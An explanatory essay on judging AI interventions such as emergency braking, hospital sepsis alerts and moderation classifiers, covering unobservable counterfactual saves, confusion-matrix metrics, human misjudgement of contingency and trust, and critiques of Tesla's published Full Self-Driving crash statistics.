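# Judging AI interventions when successes are seen and failures are not

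## What there is to count when an AI intervenes

Some AI systems intervene to prevent harm. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) slows or stops a car when its software predicts an imminent collision. Hospital software warns nurses and doctors that a patient may be about to deteriorate, and classifiers on social media platforms take down posts that break the rules. Carmakers, hospitals, platforms and regulators have to judge whether such interventions do any good, and they tend to start by counting successes. But each success is a harm that did not happen, which nobody can observe.

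*Field Study of Light-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems* (Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues, 2018) covers a year of data from 1,021 Cadillacs fitted with automatic emergency braking (AEB) and a companion system that boosts the driver's own braking. In one event, the driver was accelerating and had reached 11 mph when the AEB stopped the car in about a second. The driver never braked, and the car hit nothing. That driver would probably credit the car with preventing a crash. CBS News' *Most Drivers Say Safety Tech Has Saved Them From Crashes* reports that 57% of respondents to a Consumer Reports survey covering about 72,000 vehicles said safety features had helped prevent collisions, and that the share was 47% for forward collision warning and AEB.

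A save is an intervention that prevented a harm which would otherwise have happened. To call the stop at 11 mph a save, someone would have to know things the driver does not, including whether there was a real obstacle, whether the car was going to hit it, and whether the driver would have braked or steered in time or the other vehicle would have moved out of the way. They would also have to know whether the sudden stop did any damage of its own, such as causing the car behind to hit this one. Until someone knows this, the stop is only an apparent save, which is an intervention followed by a good outcome, whether or not it changed the outcome.

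These doubts are plausible. Flannagan and colleagues examined the 20 events in which the cars lost the most speed. The driver was also braking in 18 of them. Two ended in crashes anyway, and one may have been an unwanted activation. But in nine of the 20, including the two crashes, the gap to the vehicle ahead shrank to a metre or less, and the extra braking very likely made a difference in at least one of those. Flannagan and colleagues concluded that the extra braking was warranted in the crashes and near crashes. That seems right, but it is still a judgement about what would have happened without it.

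### Need and action

Evaluators usually begin by sorting cases by whether they needed an intervention and whether they got one. An example with invented cases and numbers shows the four possible combinations.

A hospital runs an alert system on 10,000 patient stays. Without an alert, the patient would deteriorate in 300 of them. The system alerts on 1,000 stays, and 180 of those alerts are correct.

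| Invented example | Will deteriorate if the alert stays silent | Will not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 180 correct alerts | 820 needless alerts | 1,000 |
| No alert | 120 missed cases | 8,880 correctly left alone | 9,000 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Statisticians call this a confusion matrix, and they call its cells true positives (180), false positives (820), false negatives (120) and true negatives (8,880). Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of cases needing intervention in which the system intervened, here 180 of 300, or 60%. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of interventions made in cases that needed them, here 180 of 1,000, or 18%. The base rate is the share of all cases that need an intervention, here 3%.

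Precision depends heavily on the base rate. The invented system raises an alert for about 8.5% of the patients who do not need one. If the same software were moved to a hospital where 1% of patients deteriorate, and its sensitivity and false alarm rate stayed the same, its precision would drop to about 7%. At a hospital where 6% deteriorate, its precision would be about 31%.

Real alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, have similar figures. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that use a model from Epic, a large maker of medical record software. The researchers set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. Precision then ranged from 13% to 26%, and sepsis occurred in roughly 2% to 6% of the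 visits they analysed.

The numbers in the four cells also depend on what the evaluator counts as a case. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports all four for an older version of the model, using 145,885 emergency department visits in Texas: 2,253 correct alerts, 4,930 needless ones, 3,180 missed cases and 135,522 visits with neither alert nor sepsis. That gives a sensitivity of 41.5% and a precision of 31.4%. When the study credited the same alerts, for the same patients, only with sepsis that began within the following six hours, sensitivity fell to 14.7% and precision to 7.6%.

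Cases are harder to count in driving, because a drive isn't divided into cases the way a hospital's work is divided into stays. Flannagan and colleagues logged 1,237 activations in nearly 12 million miles, but more than half lasted no longer than 0.08 seconds, at 10 mph or less. Only 370 were both faster and longer than that. The moments when the system correctly did nothing could be counted by the second, the mile or the trip, and each unit would give a different table.

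It is easy to tell when an intervention is needed on a test track, because the testers create the need themselves. Automotive Fleet's *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (2026) reported on tests of four 2026 models by AAA, the American motoring organisation. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) prevented collisions in the standardised intersection scenarios, but three of the cars failed to avoid a crash when another vehicle turned into their path. These failures are clearly missed cases, because the testers had arranged the collision course.

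Events on public roads are not staged, so counting required interventions depends on what "required" means. In *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, Betschinske and Peters (2025) found three meanings in the research on automatic emergency braking (AEB). Braking may count as required if the driver would expect it, if the situation is dangerous by some measure, or if a collision would otherwise have followed. A car that brakes hard for a cyclist it would have narrowly missed could meet the first two definitions but not the third.

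Only the last meaning fits the definition of a save, and it is the hardest to apply. Betschinske and Peters adopt it, though they concede that nobody can determine precisely what would have happened without the braking. They assume an inattentive driver who keeps to the same path at constant acceleration. When they simulated an automatic emergency braking system on drone recordings of real traffic, their rule classed 36 of its brakings as correct. In at least 18 of those, a slight change in the driver's acceleration would have avoided the collision, so whether the braking was needed depends on how inattentive one assumes the driver to be.

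### Correct alerts that change nothing

Even if everyone agrees about need, a correct alert is counted in the top left cell whether or not it makes a difference. It makes none if the staff have already been treating the patient for an hour, or if the patient dies in spite of prompt treatment.

In the Texas data, half of the 2,253 correct alerts fired after sepsis had begun, and Ostermayer and colleagues concluded that the alert was giving physicians little help. A late alert can still be useful if nobody has noticed the sepsis, so not all of that half were necessarily wasted. Not all models are so slow. Wong and colleagues found that the newer version's correct alerts came before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics, by a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the site. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*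 (2026) describes a similar check, which counted only the predictions made before doctors ordered blood cultures and intravenous antibiotics. With that restriction, the model's ability to rank patients by risk fell slightly under one definition of sepsis and not at all under two others. Each hospital therefore needs to measure how often its alerts repeat what staff already know. Even an alert that comes several hours early helps only if someone acts on it and the treatment works.

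Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, worked out how correct alerts relate to prevented harms. They start from old records, made before the alert existed, and count the patients who would have triggered it and did go on to have the bad outcome. Call that number TP, for true positives. Let ρ be the risk of the bad outcome with the intervention divided by the risk without it. If ρ is the same for every patient, then

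harms prevented = (1 − ρ) × TP.

With a perfect treatment, ρ (the share of harms that still occur despite treatment) is 0 and every correct alert prevents a harm, so the number of correct alerts is the most harms the alert can prevent. If ρ is 0.5, 100 correct alerts prevent 50 harms. Nobody can estimate ρ from the old records, because no patient in them received the intervention.

The assumption that ρ is the same for everyone may well be false. Schuler and colleagues imagine two models that each have 100 true positives and 100 false negatives, and so a sensitivity of 50%. The first flags patients who are too ill to respond to treatment, while the second flags patients who would respond. Using the second would save many more people, but a hospital that compared only sensitivities would have no reason to prefer it.

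They also ran a simulation, in which the "patients" were points drifting along a line and the intervention was a push that could come too late. With the alert threshold at a predicted risk of 40%, the stored data showed 348 correct alerts, while the same system prevented 74 bad outcomes in a simulated trial. At 60%, there were 98 correct alerts and no prevented outcomes. Chance affects these figures. At 80%, the trial showed 27 prevented outcomes against 13 correct alerts, even though the number of correct alerts was supposed to be the ceiling. Still, the number of correct alerts was clearly a poor guide to the benefit.

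### Two outcomes, of which one is visible

Statisticians use potential outcomes to say exactly what the four cells leave out. Let Y be 1 if the harm happens and 0 if it does not. Each case has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the intervention and Y(0) without it. An intervention is a save when Y(0) = 1 and Y(1) = 0. If the two values are equal, the intervention did not change whether the harm happened. If Y(0) = 0 and Y(1) = 1, the intervention caused the harm.

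Only one of the two outcomes ever happens. Once the car has braked, Y(1) has happened and Y(0) is a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened in the same case had the system acted differently. *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) credits Holland (1986) with naming this "the fundamental problem of causal inference". Better instruments do not solve it. A dashboard camera would show the stop at 11 mph in fine detail, but it would record only Y(1).

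The problem also affects the four-cell table. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) defines need by Y(0), the outcome without the intervention. A case needs the intervention if the harm would happen without it. The paper's example is a judge who decides whether to demand cash bail from an arrested person or to release that person on a signature. If the judge demands bail, nobody finds out whether the person would have committed a new crime after a plain release. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels, because an earlier decision determines which ones anyone observes. People who learn on the job from this partial feedback can make distinctive errors. With a live hospital alert, Y(0) is visible for the patients the system left alone but hidden for those it flagged, so nobody can divide the flagged patients with certainty into correct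 and needless alerts, as the table did using invented numbers.

### From 180 catches to 6 lives

In this invented example, staff were already treating 130 of the 180 patients with correct alerts, so the alert changes nothing for them. The other 50 get treatment sooner, which saves the lives of 10 and makes no difference to whether the remaining 40 survive. Some of the 820 patients with needless alerts receive treatment they did not need, and it kills 4 of them. With the alert silent, 100 of the 10,000 patients would have died. With it running, 100 − 10 + 4 = 94 die.

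The hospital would accurately report 180 catches, since the system flagged 180 patients who were on course to deteriorate. But if the harm in question is death, 10 of those catches were saves, and the net gain was 6 lives, or one for every 30 catches.

*A Model of a Randomized Experiment* (2019) sorts patients into four types, which makes the counts easy to follow. Here are the four types with the invented numbers for the same hospital, both with the alert silent and with it running.

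| Type of patient | Alert silent | Alert running | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would be saved | dies | lives | 10 |
| Would be killed | lives | dies | 4 |
| Would die regardless | dies | dies | 90 |
| Would live regardless | lives | lives | 9,896 |

With the alert silent, 100 patients die, made up of the 10 it would have saved and the 90 who die regardless. With the alert running, 94 die, made up of the 4 it kills and the same 90. The 90 cancel when one total is subtracted from the other, leaving 10 − 4 = 6 fewer deaths with the alert running. A randomised trial can estimate this difference without identifying any patient's type.

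The trial generally cannot show that the treatment saved 10 patients and killed 4. Six saved and none killed would give the same 94 deaths, and so would 50 saved and 44 killed. *On the Probability of Immunity* (Peña, 2023), which calls the four types benefited, harmed, doomed and immune, makes the same point about average effects. Some researchers deal with this by assuming that the intervention harms no one. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), on pretrial detention, has only preventable, risky and safe cases, because it assumes that detention itself never pushes anyone into crime or a missed court date. In the invented hospital, an assumption like that would turn 10 saved and 4 killed into 6 saved and none killed. *What's the Harm?* (2022) takes a more cautious approach and calculates limits on how many people an intervention could have harmed.

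The 120 missed cases do not affect the figure of 6, because the system did not alert on those patients and their outcomes are the same whether it is running or silent. Some of them might have lived if it had alerted, but the outcome with an alert, Y(1), is unseen for these patients.

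## Who sees which outcomes, and how people judge from them

Nobody working in the hypothetical hospital could know that the alert had saved 10 patients and killed 4. People judge a system by the outcomes they see, which depend on their position. When a car brakes hard, for example, its driver and the driver behind get different evidence about the same event. The table lists what each person can usually see. Entries under "Save" are apparent saves.

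| Observer | Save | Missed case | Needless intervention | Intervention-caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | A hard stop and no crash | A crash, or nothing if the driver brakes in time | Braking on an open road | A hit from behind |
| Following driver | The car ahead stops | A crash ahead | The car ahead stops for no visible reason | Running into it |
| Clinician | An alert, then a recovery | A patient who deteriorates with no alert | An alert about a patient who seems well | A complication with no obvious cause |
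| Patient | A recovery | An illness caught late | Extra tests or drugs | A side effect |
| Hospital | Alerts and survivors in its records | Whatever a search of the records turns up | Alerts that staff dismiss | Whatever staff report |
| Author of a post | A removal, which the author may dispute | The post stays up | A wrongful removal | Lost readers or income |
| Audience | Nothing | The harmful post | Nothing | Nothing, though a useful post is gone |
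| Platform | A count of removals | Posts that users report | Removals that authors appeal | Complaints |

Some failures are easy to see. When a car brakes for a shadow, the driver feels it at once and can see that the road is empty, which is why owners complain about it. Failures to act are often harder to notice. If the car fails to react and the driver brakes in time, the driver has no particular reason to think the car should have acted.

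On a social media platform, the audience sees the harmful posts that the classifier missed but not the ones it removed. Someone who scrolls past three scams in an evening can't tell whether the platform took down ten others or ten thousand. Authors notice when the platform wrongly removes their posts. The platform's staff see a large count of removals, which looks like success.

Nurses and managers in the same hospital can see different outcomes of an alert. In the invented example, 820 of the 1,000 alerts were needless, and the nurses who answered them would know that many had been. A manager reading the records afterwards would get a better impression of the alert. Only 94 of the 10,000 patients die with the alert running, so at least 906 of the 1,000 flagged patients survive. But at least 900 of the 1,000 would have survived without the alert, so the manager would find hundreds of patients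 it seemed to have saved even if it did nothing.

### Judging from the cases where both things happened

To find out whether an alert and a recovery are connected, the manager would have to compare the flagged patients with the others. Jenkins and Ward (1965), in *Judgment of Contingency Between Responses and Outcomes*, measure such a connection as the difference between two probabilities:

ΔP = | Pr(outcome after one action) − Pr(outcome after the other) |.

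They illustrate it with eye and hair colour, but the same numbers work for alerts. Suppose that 8 of 10 patients with an alert recover, and 4 of 5 without one. The recovery rate is 80% in both groups, so ΔP is 0. Someone who counts only the cases where an alert and a recovery came together has eight examples and may think the alert works. (In a real hospital, even ΔP could mislead, because the flagged patients are usually sicker.)

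Smedslund (1963) tested whether people make this mistake. Nurses looked through 100 cards showing letters that stood for symptoms and diagnoses, and judged whether a particular symptom went with a particular diagnosis. According to Jenkins and Ward, the nurses' answers had no relation to the real connection. The more often the two appeared together, the more nurses thought they were related. Smedslund concluded that adults without statistical training, if they reason statistically at all, tend to rely on the joint cases alone. Researchers who later reran the experiment argued that the original data do not support such a strong conclusion, though textbooks repeat it.

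Jenkins and Ward's own experiments are better evidence for the point that matters here. Their participants were employees of a telephone company. In one version, a player pressed one of two buttons on each of 60 trials, trying to make the word "score" light up, while a second person watched on another display. Both then rated how much control the player had over the outcome, from 0 to 100. The instructions said explicitly that control meant being able to produce "no score" as well as "score", and that the right answer might be zero. These are the median ratings from the ten pairs who played this version:

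| Chance of a score with each button | ΔP | Players' rating | Spectators' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 80% | 0 | 72.5 | 80 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 13% and 13% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% and 50% | 0.3 | 55 | 70 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.6 | 55 | 70 |

When the buttons did nothing but the score light came on 80% of the time, people thought they had more control than when the buttons made a large difference. Across all participants and problems, including a version with neutral symbols in place of scores, people's ratings of their control correlated at 0.70 with the number of successes. Once Jenkins and Ward held the number of successes constant, the ratings were not significantly related to real control.

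Spectators did no better than players, so a manager who watches from outside may make the same mistake. Keeping records didn't help either. Among the half of participants who kept some record of the trials, ratings correlated 0.73 with successes, compared with 0.62 among the rest.

Jenkins and Ward ran a second experiment, with 32 students, to test whether people had simply taken "control" to mean getting what they wanted. They asked some students how often they could produce an outcome, and how often it would appear if a coin flip chose the button. They asked others how often they could produce each of the two outcomes if they tried. The difference between each student's two estimates was unrelated to real control, so a misunderstanding of the word alone did not explain their misjudgments.

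People tend to see more influence when the outcome is common, which psychologists now call the outcome density effect. In *Judging response-outcome relations*, participants who got a summary table were less swayed by how common the outcome was than those who saw events along a time line. That is a reason to give a hospital board a table with all four cells instead of a series of case reports, but doing so requires someone to count the cases without an alert. Jenkins and Ward's players had an advantage over the board because they could press either button and always saw what followed.

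### Confidence when the rejected cases are missing

Outside the laboratory, people often see only one of the two sets of outcomes they need to compare. In a 1978 paper in *Psychological Review*, Einhorn and Hogarth asked why people have so much confidence in judgements that are often poor. They considered judgements that lead to an action, such as hiring someone, where the result of the action serves as feedback on the judgement. An employer learns how the people it hired performed, but not how the rejected applicants would have performed.

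In an invented example, an employer hires 100 of 1,000 applicants, and its judgement is no better than chance. If 60% of all applicants would do the job well, about 60 of the 100 will succeed. If the employer trains the people it hires and this raises their success rate to 80%, it will see about 80 successes and 20 failures. It will probably conclude that it is good at choosing people. About 540 of the 900 rejected applicants would have done well even without the training, but the employer never finds this out.

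The success rate in this example comes from the base rate and the training. If the employer's judgement were slightly better than chance, hiring fewer people would raise the rate further. Einhorn and Hogarth built a formal model that combined these factors with the quality of the judgement. They report in *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981) that people could learn to be overconfident in poor judgement, and remain so, under a wide range of conditions.

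A judgement is especially hard to check when acting on it affects the outcome. In Einhorn and Hogarth's example, a waiter in a busy restaurant thinks he can tell which customers will tip well, and gives them better service. If good service produces bigger tips, his predictions will come true whether or not he can tell who will tip well. He could test himself by giving poor service to some of the customers he expects to tip well and good service to some of the others, but he will lose money if his predictions are right.

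Doctors are in the same position when a sepsis alert prompts them to give antibiotics. If the patient gets worse, the alert seems to have been right, and if the patient recovers, the antibiotics seem to have worked, so neither result counts against the alert. To learn more, the hospital would have to withhold some alerts or treatments, which could do much more harm than losing a tip.

A content moderator who takes down a dangerous-looking post can check whether it broke the rules, but not whether it would have hurt anyone. If the only measure of success is how many rule-breaking posts came down, the moderator could become very confident that removals prevent harm without ever seeing a case that tests that belief.

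### When people see the machine make a mistake

The evidence so far suggests that people will give AI systems too much credit. But there is also good evidence that people abandon a useful system after seeing its errors. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which participants chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's.

In the first study, 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer. They used real application data to predict how well past students had done compared with their classmates. Some participants made 15 forecasts and saw the true result after each. Others saw the model's forecasts and the results, saw both their own forecasts and the model's with the results, or skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on 10 more students, at $1 for each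 forecast within 5 percentiles of the true result.

Betting on the model would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for betting on themselves, but people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. On a scale from 1 to 5, confidence in the model averaged 2.49 among people who had seen only its results and 3.04 among those who had seen no results. Seeing their own mistakes, which were larger on average than the model's, did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

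Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model and the human make forecasts, and the model did better for 610 of them. As a group, the 741 were still among the least likely to choose the model. The effect also appeared when people chose between the model and another participant, so pride in their own forecasts cannot fully explain it.

The result held up in another task, predicting how US states rank by number of departing airline passengers, where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. The first version of that study, with 410 participants, gave weaker results. Among those who had seen the model do better, the drop in willingness to use it could have been chance (p = 0.11). Dietvorst and colleagues then repeated the study with 1,036 people and found a clear effect.

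People do not necessarily dislike algorithms in general. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. This is compatible with the earlier finding if people start out trusting algorithms and lose that trust when they watch one fail.

*People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, presented by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman in 2026, reports four experiments comparing mistakes that even people with little expertise confidently recognise with mistakes that were just as wrong but harder to spot. The blatant mistakes put people off more, both with a predictive model and with a large language model on a reasoning task. Participants also avoided another person who made a blatant mistake in much the same way,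 so what Dietvorst and colleagues found may be partly a general dislike of obvious incompetence. When a sepsis model gives a slightly low risk score to a patient who later falls ill, the mistake is harder to spot than a car braking on an empty road, but it may be far more serious.

People also reject advice for reasons unrelated to past errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares members of the US public with a sample from the military academy at West Point, all using a decision support system. The public rejected correct advice 45.1% of the time, and the West Point group 44.4%. The experiment defined algorithm aversion narrowly, as not following correct advice, and some of those people may have trusted their own judgment.

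Explaining how a model works may not be enough to make people more willing to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), an experiment with 280 participants, making the model transparent had no significant effect, but people were more willing to use it if they could adjust its predictions.

### False alarms and misses damage trust differently

For warning systems, "trust" covers two kinds of behaviour. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler call the tendency to act when an alert sounds "compliance" and the tendency not to act while there is no alert "reliance" (*Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*). A nurse who goes to the bedside after every alert has high compliance, while one who stops checking patients because the system is quiet has high reliance.

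Logically, compliance should depend on precision, and reliance on how often silence is correct. False alarms would then reduce compliance only, and misses would reduce reliance only. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students, who kept a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. After some practice, they did 80 trials of 30 seconds each, half of which contained a failure. One group worked without help and another had a perfect alarm. The remaining two groups had alarms that were right on 60% of trials but made opposite errors:

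| Alarm | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms | Correct silences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 0 | 32 | 8 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 32 | 0 | 40 |

The misses reduced only reliance, but the false alarms reduced both reliance and compliance. Students with the false-alarm-prone system tracked the target worse than those with the perfect alarm even before any alarm had sounded in a trial, presumably because they were checking the gauge. They didn't need to check it, because their system never missed a failure and the researchers had told them which kind of error to expect.

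The false alarms also harmed students' ability to spot failures more than the misses did. Students without an alarm scored 3.03 on d′, a measure of how well someone tells real failures from normal readings. Those with the miss-prone alarm scored 2.61, which was not significantly lower than 3.03, but those with the false-alarm-prone alarm scored significantly lower, at 2.04. The last group still responded to 93% of the true alarms, but they also reported a failure on 35% of the false ones. With about eight students in each group, the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

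The misses may have done little damage because the students could see them. After every trial, the screen flashed green or red to show whether the student's answer was right, so students found out within seconds when the alarm had missed a failure. Those with the miss-prone alarm learned to watch the gauge and caught about 95% of the failures the alarm missed. A nurse gets no such signal when the software misses a patient. Nurses may therefore rely too much on the system when it is quiet, while false alarms lead them to give its alerts less attention.

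Needless alerts are also far more common in practice than in the experiment. The experiment's false-alarm-prone system had a precision of 56%, more than twice that of the sepsis model that Wong and colleagues tested. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers usually set alarm thresholds very low to miss as few critical events as possible, and most of the alarms are therefore false. Operators then respond more slowly or less often, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect.

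Driving has the same problem. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, point out that collisions are so rare that only a small share of warnings will come before a near-collision, and that earlier warnings would probably mean more false alarms. Earlier warnings did help in their experiment, in which 46 young drivers watched dashcam videos and located the hazard in each one. On average, the drivers responded 77 milliseconds after the hazard began to develop if a beep came half a second beforehand, and 289 milliseconds after if the beep came just as it began. Every video contained a hazard, so none of these beeps was needless. False alarms make warnings less useful, but Song and Wolfe also cite simulator studies in which warnings with false alarm rates above 20% still helped people brake sooner.

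### When to expect too much credit, and when too little

People will probably overrate a system if things usually turn out well anyway and they learn little about the cases it left alone. Drivers whose cars seldom brake for nothing are in this position, as are hospital managers who read the records of flagged patients. Some of the drivers in the Consumer Reports survey may have overrated their cars for this reason. Overrating should be worse when people act on the system's output, because their action can produce a good result that they then credit to the prediction.

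People are more likely to underrate an AI system when its errors are obvious to anyone and its successes leave no trace. A platform's audience is in this position, and so is a driver who keeps getting stuck behind a car that brakes for shadows. Timing also matters. If people trust an algorithm until they see it fail, users surveyed in the first month could rate it very differently from users surveyed just after a blatant error, even if the software had not changed.

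A nurse who gets four or five needless alerts for every correct one may stop responding, and miss a patient whom an alert would have saved. But if most alerts are needless and staff already know about the problems the correct ones flag, low compliance may be a fair judgement of the system's worth.

The experiments were short and the stakes were small, with no months of use and no patient deaths, so these predictions cover the direction of the effects but not their size. They still suggest that the people closest to a system can give opposite answers about whether it works. A platform's managers, who see a million removals, could honestly think their classifier is excellent, while users, who see only the content it left up, think it barely works.

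## What published success figures can and cannot show

Evaluators usually start with a figure that a carmaker, hospital or platform has published about its own system. Such a figure can be accurate and still mislead, because the operator chose which successes to count and what to compare them with.

### Crash rates with Tesla's system switched on

Tesla, which has published more than most, presents evidence for European approval of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, on its *Article 39* dashboard. FSD is software that steers, brakes and changes lanes while a human driver watches the road and remains responsible. Tesla compares the number of collisions per mile with FSD on to the number in manually driven Teslas that had automatic emergency braking (AEB) and other safety features. A collision counts as major if it sets off an airbag or another restraint that can fire only once.

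These figures cover January to October 2025 in North America, except that the last column compares the same FSD miles with manual driving in Europe:

| Road type | Major collisions with FSD | FSD rate per million miles | Manual rate per million miles | Ratio | Ratio to manual driving in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 142 | 0.118 | 0.213 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Arterial (main through roads) | 29 | 0.144 | 0.459 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
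| Urban collector (busy town streets) | 162 | 0.383 | 0.760 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Local access (residential streets) | 49 | 0.597 | 0.999 | 0.60 | 0.96 |

A ratio of 0.55 means 45% fewer major collisions per mile. Within North America, the differences are too large to be luck. FSD did about as well as European drivers on highways and residential streets. Tesla considers this a good result because driving in Europe is safer, but a comparison across two continents can't separate the effect of the software from that of the roads.

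Tesla was right to separate the figures by road type, because pooling them would have credited FSD with the safety of highways. FSD users drove 63% of their miles on highways, where major collisions are rarest, while manual drivers drove only 46% of theirs there. Across all roads combined, FSD's collision rate is 61% lower than the manual rate. When FSD's rate is adjusted to the manual drivers' mix of roads, it is 48% lower.

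Other differences between the two sets of miles could matter just as much. Tesla states that its fleet comparisons are observational associations, not causal estimates, and do not control for traffic, weather, time of day or driving difficulty. Drivers decide when to switch FSD on, and may prefer to when the driving is easy.

Suppose, for example, that FSD has no effect on safety, and that the highway rate of major collisions per million miles is 0.1 in easy conditions and 0.5 in hard ones. If people do 30% of their manual driving in hard conditions, but only 5% of their driving with FSD, the manual rate will be 0.22 and the FSD rate 0.12, a ratio of 0.55, the same as Tesla's. Drivers would need a strong preference for using FSD in easy conditions to produce this gap. Real drivers may have a weaker preference, but the published figures don't show how strong it is.

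There are reasons to expect drivers to favor Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) somewhat more in easier conditions. Tesla's user manual warns that rain, fog, direct sun or low light can significantly degrade FSD's performance. A driver who heeds that warning will drive manually through fog, and any crash there will be counted as a manual-driving crash. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has been investigating FSD crashes in poor visibility and notes that the system relies entirely on cameras to sense the road.

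Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, makes a similar point about a safety report that Tesla published in November 2025. FSD has reportedly turned itself off in sun glare, which is also hard for people to drive in, so the miles it drives may be easier ones. People who pay for FSD may also be more careful drivers, or live in richer areas with better roads.

Koopman also objected to the baseline. Tesla had advertised seven times fewer major collisions than the US average, but the average American car is more than 12 years old and lacks many of the safety features of a new one. Koopman calculated that, on one of Tesla's measures, an advantage of 5.9 times over the average car shrank to 1.8 times over other Teslas with active safety features. The dashboard's main comparison uses these newer Teslas, and its highway ratio of 0.55 is also an advantage of 1.8 times. Tesla still publishes a comparison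 with its oldest cars, in which FSD's highway rate is 82% lower instead of 45%.

Tesla defends the comparison within its own fleet as the most direct and statistically valid one, because all the cars report collisions through the same equipment. This is a good answer to some objections, such as Koopman's argument that the worst crashes can destroy the equipment that reports them. If that happens equally often with FSD on and off, it won't change the ratio much. But using the same equipment doesn't correct for differences in how hard the FSD miles and the manual miles are to drive.

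### When the driver prevents the crash

After turning FSD on, drivers still choose when to intervene, and FSD looks safer in the collision statistics when they are better at catching its mistakes. If the car starts to pull out in front of a lorry and the driver brakes just in time, the driver has prevented a crash that the software would have caused, but this counts in the statistics as FSD driving without a crash.

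Tesla partly allows for this by attributing a collision to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. This includes crashes where the driver took over too late, and may also include some that the driver caused by taking over. Koopman thinks five seconds is too short, since surprised drivers can take much longer to respond and NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. But even a 30-second rule would miss every takeover that prevented a collision.

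Tesla's tests on fixed routes give some idea of how often drivers step in. Its trained drivers took FSD through Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Munich, Paris and Rome, and scored each encounter with a junction, crossing or other road feature. An encounter failed if the driver had to take over to keep the car safe or within the law. Adding up Tesla's results gives 2,267 failures in about 233,000 encounters, or 1%. At stop signs the failure rate was 7%.

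That is nearly four failures for each drive of roughly an hour, although one takeover at a junction may have counted under more than one heading. Tesla also reports no safety-critical events in any of these tests. Both results can be true, because the driver could step in. Some of the takeovers probably prevented only a minor error, such as driving in a bus lane, while others may have prevented a collision. Nobody can tell how many collisions were prevented, because the drivers took over before the outcome was known.

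Tesla also measures how often AEB activates. In North America, it activated 74% to 84% less often per mile with FSD than in manual driving. Tesla counts each activation as a sign of a near miss, so fewer is better, though a carmaker advertising AEB might count each one as a save. Tesla's interpretation is reasonable, but an alert driver who takes over early will also prevent AEB from activating.

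Tesla's European test fleet provides some evidence on the effect of hidden takeovers, because its drivers are told to use FSD with as little human input as possible. On residential streets, AEB activated 683 times per million miles when this fleet used FSD, compared with 654 times for customers driving manually. In North America, the rate on such streets was 84% lower when customers supervised FSD than when they drove manually. Hidden takeovers could explain part of that contrast. But the European figure is based on only 37 activations, from more than one version of the software, and on other types of road the test fleet's rate was at least 70% lower than the manual rate. Takeovers are therefore unlikely to account for all of FSD's advantage on this measure.

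Tesla argues that the driver's ability to take over is part of the safety design, and that judging FSD on its manoeuvres alone would mischaracterise it. This is a fair point for a regulator deciding whether to allow the car and its driver on the road together. For that decision, the collision rate is the right measure if the comparison is fair. But that rate is a poor guide to how well the software would do with a less attentive driver, and drivers may become less attentive if they seldom see FSD make a mistake.

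The dashboard also includes a compilation of videos in which FSD avoids collisions at the last second. Tesla states that FSD was on throughout every clip and that no driver intervened. The clips show that FSD can react well in these situations. But Tesla picked them, and requiring that no driver intervened excludes every case in which a driver had to prevent a crash. To learn how often FSD avoids a collision, an evaluator would need all comparable situations, including those that ended in a crash or a takeover.

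### What more miles can settle

The latest European figures are even more favourable. EVwire (2026), a trade site, reports that between April 10 and July 26, 2026, Teslas using FSD covered 41.9 million km of highway in five European countries without a collision. People driving Teslas manually had 88 collisions in 429.3 million km. At that rate, the FSD drivers would have had eight or nine, so zero is very unlikely to be luck. By September, according to EVwire, Tesla claimed 4.1 times fewer crashes over 102 million km in Europe.

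More miles reduce the role of chance, but they don't make the comparison fairer. If drivers choose FSD for the easy trips, ten times as many trips will give a more precise estimate of the same biased ratio.

Electrek, an electric vehicle news site, wrote that a Reuters investigation had found that Tesla's choice of comparison inflated its safety claims about threefold. It also wrote that 10 of 11 independent traffic safety researchers were critical of Tesla's report. In Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators*, a spokesperson for the European Transport Safety Council, a watchdog group, said Tesla should give the data to a university and have a qualified researcher verify it.

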